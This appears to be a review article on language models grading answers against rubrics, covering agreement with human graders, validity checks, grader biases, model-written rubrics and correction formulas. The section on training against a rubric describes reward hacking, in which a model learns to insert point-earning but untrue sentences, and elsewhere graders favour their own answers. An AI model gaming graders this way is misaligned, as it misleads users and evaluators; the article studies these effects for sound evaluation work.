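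A new version of a model can also grade more harshly or leniently than the old one. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, which would look like a sudden decline in pupils' writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would be enough to detect a shift of that size. Detecting the smallest shift among the study's five version changes, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

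Human-scored essays can also help correct a model's severity. With 100 of them, Sunkavalli reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction and 10% afterward. But it then also wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Shifting every score by the same amount can't fix a model that ranks essays differently from people, or one that is generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, as the models were on some of the English essay sets.

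### When the choice of grader hardly matters

Lin found that differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, while differences in the graders' severity accounted for just 0.2%. Six stronger graders gave similar scores. When a grader marked the same answer again, it gave exactly the same score 73% of the time.

The answer key is probably the main reason the studies differ. When Lin removed the detailed criteria for 12 of the 24 questions but kept the official answer where there was one, the ICC stayed at 0.88 to 0.89. Without the official answer, the graders had to work out the answer themselves, and the ICC fell to 0.63 while scores rose by 7% of full marks. Sunkavalli's essays had no official answer, and the graders in Lin's study barely distinguished between essays too. The studies also used different models, so the answer key may not explain all of the difference.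 No person marked the Taiwanese answers, so these results can't show whether the models would agree with a teacher.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, reports agreement that falls between these extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded long research reports from three AI systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts (κ = 0.53). They disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. Claude gave OpenAI's system a score of 0.62, and Gemini gave it 0.77. Both ranked the three systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Claude as the grader.

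A model's agreement with itself is the easiest kind to get. In Sunkavalli's study, between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats came from temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Setting the temperature to zero makes a grader more consistent but not more accurate.

### What improves agreement

The best-supported way to improve agreement is to write specific criteria for each task. *SoK* (2026), a review of grading methods for legal answers, concludes that this does the most to make automatic graders agree with human ones. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers with and without criteria. Adding criteria raised its agreement with people (κ) from 0.61 to 0.68 for summaries and from 0.49 to 0.79 for other written content. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) notes, however, that people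 tend to agree more on one overall mark for an essay than on separate marks for its qualities.

Yes-or-no criteria also seem to improve agreement. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between people and model graders was about 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also give partial credit. The measure was macro F1, which weights each possible verdict equally (HealthBench's grader scored 0.71 against physicians on the same measure). Much of the gap between the two formats comes from chance agreement, because random guessing scores about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. Graded scales can do well when the measure counts near misses as partial agreement. On 100 chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini's verdicts on factual accuracy matched the reference label 87% of the time, with a κ of 0.64. On the four graded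 criteria, exact matches ranged from 38% to 58%, but weighted κ for naturalness was 0.72. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so this is weak evidence about agreement with people.

Example answers have a smaller and less certain effect. Rao and Callison-Burch tested them on human-graded student answers to college chemistry questions. With five graded examples, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders on 80.7% of 819 verdicts, up from 78.0% without examples. The examples corrected 54 verdicts and made 32 wrong. On the chatbot conversations, removing the examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini and 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano, but raised it by 2.1 for a small Llama model. Each setup ran only once, so differences this small could be chance. These tests used only a handful of graded answers. Providing an example for every level of a scale might help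 more with criteria that are scored by degree.

Asking about one criterion at a time mainly reduces the halo effect, in which an overall impression of an answer influences the marks for its separate qualities. Sunkavalli measured this as the correlation that remained between a model's marks for different qualities after accounting for how good the essay was. The correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when the model marked each quality in a separate call, with decreases in five of the six models tested. Separate calls make the marks more informative but don't necessarily bring them closer to human marks, and a rubric with ten criteria needs ten calls.

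Adding graders helps only if they differ in useful ways. In Lin's study, panels of two and of six had almost the same average reliability (0.92), and the larger panel mainly protected against a badly chosen pair. Two weak graders can outvote a good one. When Rao and Callison-Burch combined Gemini, GPT-5.4 nano and the small Llama model by majority vote on the chatbot conversations, the panel got 57.1% of labels exactly right, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone. A panel also can't correct mistakes that its members share. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), when people said a criterion wasn't met, three model graders nearly always agreed, but when people said it was met, the graders agreed in only 22% to 49% of cases.

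In adjudication, graders discuss their disagreements or a third person settles them. This produces better reference grades if the discussion turns up something one grader missed. For *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people independently graded answers to 125 requests and then settled on final grades. Their first grades matched 85.8% of the time. The automated grader matched their first grades 86.6% and 87.9% of the time, and the settled grades 88.3% of the time. So adjudication barely changed the automated grader's measured agreement, although it can change the grade on an individual answer. Agreement between people should be calculated from their first grades, because settled grades agree by definition.

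### When experts reasonably differ

Some disagreements remain even when no grader has made a mistake. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that reached the right conclusion but didn't cite a decisive section of the law. The marking rules allow 0 to 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 points for one with good reasoning, but they don't cover a missing citation. One examiner gave the answer 1 point, and the other two gave it 7 and 8. Three model graders gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6, and all pointed out the missing section.

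No examiner thought the answer deserved a 5 or a 6, but their average is 5.3, so the model graders look very accurate if that average counts as the truth. The people who wrote the rule have to decide how much the citation matters. Until they do, even a more capable grader can't find the right mark.

When two graders disagree, a tester can tell a mistake from a reasonable difference by asking each to point to the passage that decided their verdict. A grader who overlooked the other's passage or misread the criterion will usually change their verdict. If both read the passage the same way but draw different conclusions, the rubric is incomplete or the graders have different standards. Blind regrading also helps, because a grader who gives the same answer 1 point on Monday and 7 on Friday isn't applying a consistent standard.

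The cases experts will dispute are hard to predict. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes 81.8% of the variance in physicians' disagreement to the individual case, and little to the physician or the rubric. Physicians disagreed no more on cases they considered medically ambiguous than on others. They disagreed somewhat more when the conversation lacked information, a problem a test writer can fix, but such factors explained only about 3% of the variance.

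The teachers can add the pupil's "20% of less money" to the rubric as an acceptable answer. Other disputes are about what makes an answer good, such as whether a reply to a frightened patient should open with survival rates. Dropping every disputed criterion would leave gaps in what the test covers, so the tester can instead score those criteria once by each standard and check whether the models' ranking changes. If it does, the results should include both rankings and explain the choice between them.

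## Whether rubric scores measure answer quality

Suppose a teacher's rubric for the coat question gives 4 points for a worked example, 3 for using the word "percentage" and 3 for writing at least five sentences. A pupil writes five sentences about percentages, with an example in which the price drops from 100 to 80 and then rises by 20, back to 100. The answer is wrong, because the rise should be 20% of 80, which is 16. Any two graders will still give it 10 out of 10, and will do so again if they regrade it a week later.

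High agreement shows that graders can apply a rubric consistently. Showing that the rubric measures answer quality, which is called validity, requires separate evidence.

### Five checks on a rubric

| Check | Example for the coat question | Problem it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts review the criteria | Teachers list what a good explanation needs, then compare their lists with the rubric | The rubric never asks for the reason |
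| Scores match blind expert judgment | Other teachers rank 30 explanations without seeing the scores or the writers' names | Teachers prefer answers with low scores |
| A relevant change moves the right criterion | Someone changes "4% lower" to "4% higher" and nothing else | The answer keeps its points for the figure, or loses points for the calculation |
| An irrelevant change has no effect | Someone adds a friendly paragraph with no new information | The score rises |
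| Scores predict a practical outcome | Pupils read an explanation, then try a new percentages problem | Explanations with higher scores don't help pupils more |

The last check takes the most work, but a good result on another measure is a poor substitute for it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organization Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of general capability. That index isn't a rubric score, but a high rubric score also leaves doubt about whether anyone could use the work.

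A comparison with experts is blind only if they give their verdicts before seeing the grader's. For *RubRIX* (2026), a rubric for risks in AI replies to caregivers, three of the researchers reviewed 150 replies without knowing which model had written each one. They were asked whether the model grader's verdict was appropriate, and they accepted it in 137 cases (91%). But they had already seen the verdict, and a plausible verdict is easy to accept. Two outside researchers agreed with the grader 88% of the time.

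### Changing one thing in an answer

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether model graders notice a single relevant change. They used questions with expert-written criteria from HealthBench and *RubricBench* (2026), a collection of paired answers. For each question, they prepared an answer that met every criterion, then edited it slightly so that it failed one. The grader succeeded only if it marked that criterion as unmet and all the others as met. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 27% of the edited answers and Llama 3.1 405B on 34%.

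This standard is demanding, because a grader that judges each of ten criteria correctly 88% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all ten right for only 28% of answers. Still, about one wrong verdict in eight is too many for anyone using the criteria to find out what went wrong.

The graders did a little better, at 31% and 37%, when Qian and colleagues also told them which broader quality each criterion belonged to. A two-step method, in which the grader first picked the broad areas with problems and then checked only those, didn't help. When the edits affected several areas, this method lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 24% to 16%, because if the grader missed a problem area in the first step, it never checked the criteria in that area.

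The halo effect can also make graders fail this check. *DETECT* (2025) examined simplified German texts, which should be easy to read and keep the meaning of the original. Model graders' marks for simplicity and meaning correlated above 0.8, compared with 0.25 for people's marks. The models' marks for meaning matched people's fairly well (0.77), but their marks for simplicity didn't (0.28). The models' two marks would therefore give a developer mostly the same information.

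### Length and preference for a grader's own answers

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) cites research from 2023 and 2024 in which model graders were sensitive to answer length and favored their own answers. Those graders are several generations old, so current graders may not have the same biases to the same degree.

Measuring length bias takes care because a longer answer may be better. To isolate the effect of length, researchers can pad an answer without adding information, as in the table above, or have an expert shorten it without removing any.

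Preference for a grader's own answers is harder to detect, since the grader's developer may simply have the better model. It helps to have two models grade each other's answers as well as their own, and to have experts grade a blind sample. Here is an invented example:

| Grader | Model A's answers | Model B's answers | A's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Model B | 72 | 74 | −2 |
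| Blind experts | 75 | 72 | 3 |

A's lead is 12 points larger when A does the scoring than when B does. The experts' scores suggest that A overstates its own lead by 7 points and B understates it by 5. Without the experts' scores, a tester would know that at least one of the models was biased, but not which.

A model can favor its own answers when grading even if it doesn't recognize them. If it has learned something false about percentages, it will make that mistake in its answers and accept it as a grader. Putting the correct fact in the criterion should reduce this kind of bias, but it won't stop a grader from giving higher scores to a familiar style. Shared errors or a familiar style could explain why GDPval's grader agreed less with experts on work by strong OpenAI models.

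### Rubrics written by models

Experts need hours or weeks to write good rubrics, so many researchers have models write them instead. Siro and colleagues tested this practice with their GER-Eval framework. They asked five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to write general criteria for four kinds of text. The models then graded texts with their own criteria and with human-written ones.

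The models wrote five to eight criteria for most kinds of text. When a model had only a description of the task, between 67% and 92% of its criteria matched one that people had used. Most of the criteria were therefore relevant, but the rubrics may have been incomplete, because a rubric whose only criterion was fluency could score 100% on this measure.

Siro and colleagues also compared the models' scores with human scores. In this comparison the models applied the human-written criteria, so it tests the graders more than their rubrics:

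| Kind of text | Correlation with human scores |
| --- | --- |
| Chat replies | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Answers to users' requests | 0.31 to 0.65 |
| News summaries | 0.24 to 0.58 |
| Biomedical summaries | −0.09 to 0.30 |

(The paper's text gives 0.8 to 0.9 for answers to users' requests, which contradicts its table.) GPT-4o graded the biomedical summaries once with example scores in its prompt and once without. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.73 with each other, but at only 0.30 and 0.14 with human scores. GPT-4o therefore graded fairly consistently, but it measured something other than what people valued.

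When other models applied criteria written by GPT-4o or Llama, their scores agreed moderately to well on chat replies, with intraclass correlations of 0.40 to 0.81. On biomedical summaries, every value was below 0.20. Siro and colleagues conclude that each model judges quality by a different standard. The criteria were also very broad, such as "depth" and "accuracy", and more specific ones might have worked better across models. Siro and colleagues also conclude that closed models do better than open ones, but this rests mainly on GPT-4o's results. GPT-4o mini, which is also closed, had the lowest correlations with human scores on both kinds of summary.

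Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, examined rubrics for individual questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics for 300 HealthBench questions, and a smaller Qwen model used them to grade answers written by people. The table compares the resulting scores with those the same grader gave when it used the physicians' rubrics:

| Who wrote the rubric | Rank correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | Average score |
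| --- | --- | --- |
| Model without examples | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Model with physicians' rubrics for random questions | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Model trained on physicians' rubrics | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Model with physicians' rubrics for similar questions | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Physicians | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Showing the model rubrics for 20 similar questions worked best. It brought the average score close to the 0.37 from the physicians' rubrics, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.55, so many individual answers still got quite different scores. The trained model imitated the wording of the physicians' rubrics well, but the scores from its rubrics matched the physicians' no better than scores from rubrics written with random examples.

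Dhole also found that, without examples, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no counterpart in the model's rubrics, and 56% of the model's criteria had none in the physicians'. With similar examples, both figures fell to about 41%, but the model repeated itself more. The similarity measure probably counts shared words, in which case it would miss some criteria that make the same point in different language. A criterion may also be good even if no physician wrote it.

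One of Dhole's examples has a worse problem, because the model that wrote the rubric got the negative criteria the wrong way round. In the example, a woman in labor at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric has five positive criteria worth 17 points in total and five negative ones worth −17. An answer loses 5 points if it avoids suggesting home treatment without professional care, and 4 if it doesn't downplay the urgency. A reply that meets all ten criteria scores zero, while one that meets the five positive criteria and does everything the negative ones were meant to penalize gets full marks.

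Dhole describes the rubrics written without examples as generic and lacking in detail, but reversed penalties could explain much of their average score of −0.04. The rubric written with similar examples also has one reversed penalty. Scoring one answer that a physician considers excellent would have exposed the mistake.

Better methods of writing rubrics have helped only a little so far. Qian and colleagues had a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, either list criteria directly or build a tree, dividing the question into broad qualities and then into smaller ones. Two model judges checked how many of the experts' criteria each rubric covered. The direct lists covered 52% according to one judge and 42% according to the other, and the trees covered 57% and 44%, so both methods missed roughly half. The choice of judge made more difference than the method. Averaging the results of several direct lists,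 which shouldn't change the expected coverage, also gave 57% with the first judge.

The team also tested criteria on six trial answers of varying quality and kept those that best separated strong answers from weak ones and on which two graders agreed. Of the criteria kept, 18% didn't fit the task. A criterion can separate answers because the strong ones happen to share an irrelevant feature, much as a flawed multiple-choice item can have high discrimination. Removing unsuitable criteria before the selection solved that problem, but graders still picked the answer people preferred only 49.9% of the time, compared with 48.1% for criteria written without selection. A coin toss would get 50%, although ties may have counted as errors. In a separate comparison, reweighting the criteria changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

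*RubricBench* compares graders that use no rubric, their own rubric or a human-written one. Graders chose the human-preferred answer less often with their own rubrics than with human-written ones, and more computing time didn't close the gap. Models can draft useful rubrics, but an expert still has to add what is missing, check the direction of every penalty and try the rubric on real answers.

### TASTE

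For some work, experts may not agree on a list of criteria. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such case, the judging of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

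In the first scores, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, the preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about matched those of colleagues outside the discussion 68% of the time. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Because this estimate covers only the clearest cases, it doesn't show how often researchers agree in general.

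The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, did no better than could be expected from guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%. Fable 5's result is only about two standard errors above chance, and even that overstates the certainty because some proposals appear in up to ten pairs.

Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the models' mistakes. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite the rubric's instruction not to focus on that. When both proposals answered the same question, this drove 42% of the models' written justifications. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs,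 so the models judged only about three more pairs correctly.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. The labels are also quick predictions about research that nobody has carried out. They show which proposals experts prefer, but a model that disagreed with them might sometimes be right about which project would succeed.

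### Training against a rubric

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, as Chen and colleagues describe in their survey. This training makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns points, which would improve its answers if the rubric and the grader were perfect.

The model can also learn to exploit gaps in the rubric. A model trained on the coat rubric might learn to write "the two percentages apply to different amounts" in every answer about prices, even when it isn't true. A grader that looks only for that sentence will still give those answers points, so scores rise while customers get worse explanations.

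In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects something similar in a current model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In Mowshowitz's view, the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and it doesn't show that training on rubrics is the cause.

A developer can test for the problem by having experts compare answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. If the rubric score has risen from 60 to 80 but the experts prefer the new answers only half the time, the model has mostly learned to satisfy the rubric. Scoring the answers with a rubric not used in training takes less work, but that rubric may have the same gaps.

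### Correcting for grader errors

If people have checked a sample of a grader's verdicts, a tester can correct the pass rate for its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The observed pass rate combines good answers that passed correctly with bad ones that passed by mistake:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

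Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 70% of a model's answers. The true rate of good answers is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. Of 1,000 answers, about 714 are good. The grader passes 643 of these and 57 of the 286 bad ones, for a total of 700. The correction is small because the 71 good answers it fails nearly cancel the 57 bad ones it passes. If the grader passed 90% of the answers, the formula would give a true rate of 1.00.

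The formula assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for every model. Suppose model B hides its errors in fluent prose, so the grader catches only 60% of its bad answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed pass rate | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Corrected with a specificity of 0.80 for both | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Grader's actual specificity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| True rate | 0.71 | 0.64 |

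B scores higher than A before and after the shared correction, even though A is better. A shared correction cannot fix a wrong ranking, because applying the same rule to every score keeps the scores in the same order, as long as the grader is better than chance. A ranking can be wrong because the grader prefers its own answers, or because a model was trained against the grader and so gives more of the answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

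To fix this, people can check a random sample of each model's answers and calculate the grader's error rates separately for each model. The samples need to be large. Among 100 of A's answers, only about 30 would be bad, so the estimated specificity could easily be off by seven percentage points. That alone would put A's corrected rate anywhere from 0.68 to 0.74, which is too wide a range to distinguish models with similar scores. The people who check the answers also make mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for.

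### Overall judgment or itemized criteria

The strongest recent evidence for overall judgment comes from law. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected model-written answers to 30 real legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practicing lawyers scored answers with rubrics 1,539 times and chose the better of two answers 1,530 times. On average, rankings based on their choices had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended ranking, compared with 0.15 for rankings based on their rubric scores. With three levels, swapping two adjacent levels lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the choices produced roughly one such swap in every five tasks. Choices also matched the intended ranking better than rubric scores did when models graded the answers.

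A correlation of 0.15 is very poor for those rubrics, but it doesn't show that itemized criteria are the problem. The lawyers who chose between answers were judging overall quality and also comparing two answers side by side, and either could explain their success. A further study could separate the two by having some lawyers give each answer an overall mark on its own and others compare two answers criterion by criterion. The researchers also set the intended quality levels themselves. If they made the weaker answers worse in ways the rubrics didn't mention, the low correlation shows that the rubrics were incomplete.

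*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) reports a similar result for teaching materials. Expert teachers and a model grader evaluated learning activities that several AI systems had designed. The teachers' comments distinguished the systems better than their numerical ratings did. The model grader was consistent, but its scores for the systems never differed by more than 7% of the scale, and it scored them all near the maximum on criteria such as inclusivity. The paper suggests that standard rubrics may miss what makes teaching good.

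Other results support itemized criteria. Dhole found that Qwen graders recognized the better of two health answers more often with criteria written for the question than with five general criteria or none. This was an easy test, though, because a model had written the worse answers to fit the rubrics of unrelated questions. Rao and Callison-Burch add that separate verdicts, unlike a preference for one answer over another, let a tester find unreliable criteria and show a developer what to improve.

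Experts making an overall judgment can also weigh criteria differently. In the TASTE discussions, 21% of the disagreements were about how to weigh a proposal's importance, feasibility and novelty, and another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal. A rubric can set the weights in advance, but they will still reflect somebody's view. It can also help an expert notice a detail they would otherwise miss, such as one wrong dose in a polished page of medical advice.

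Itemized criteria are better when experts can say beforehand what an answer must contain or avoid, while overall judgment is better when quality depends on how the parts fit together, as in a legal brief or a research plan. A tester who frequently needs scores can use a rubric for most answers and have experts do a blind comparison on a small sample. If the two methods favor different models, someone should read the answers before anyone publishes a ranking.
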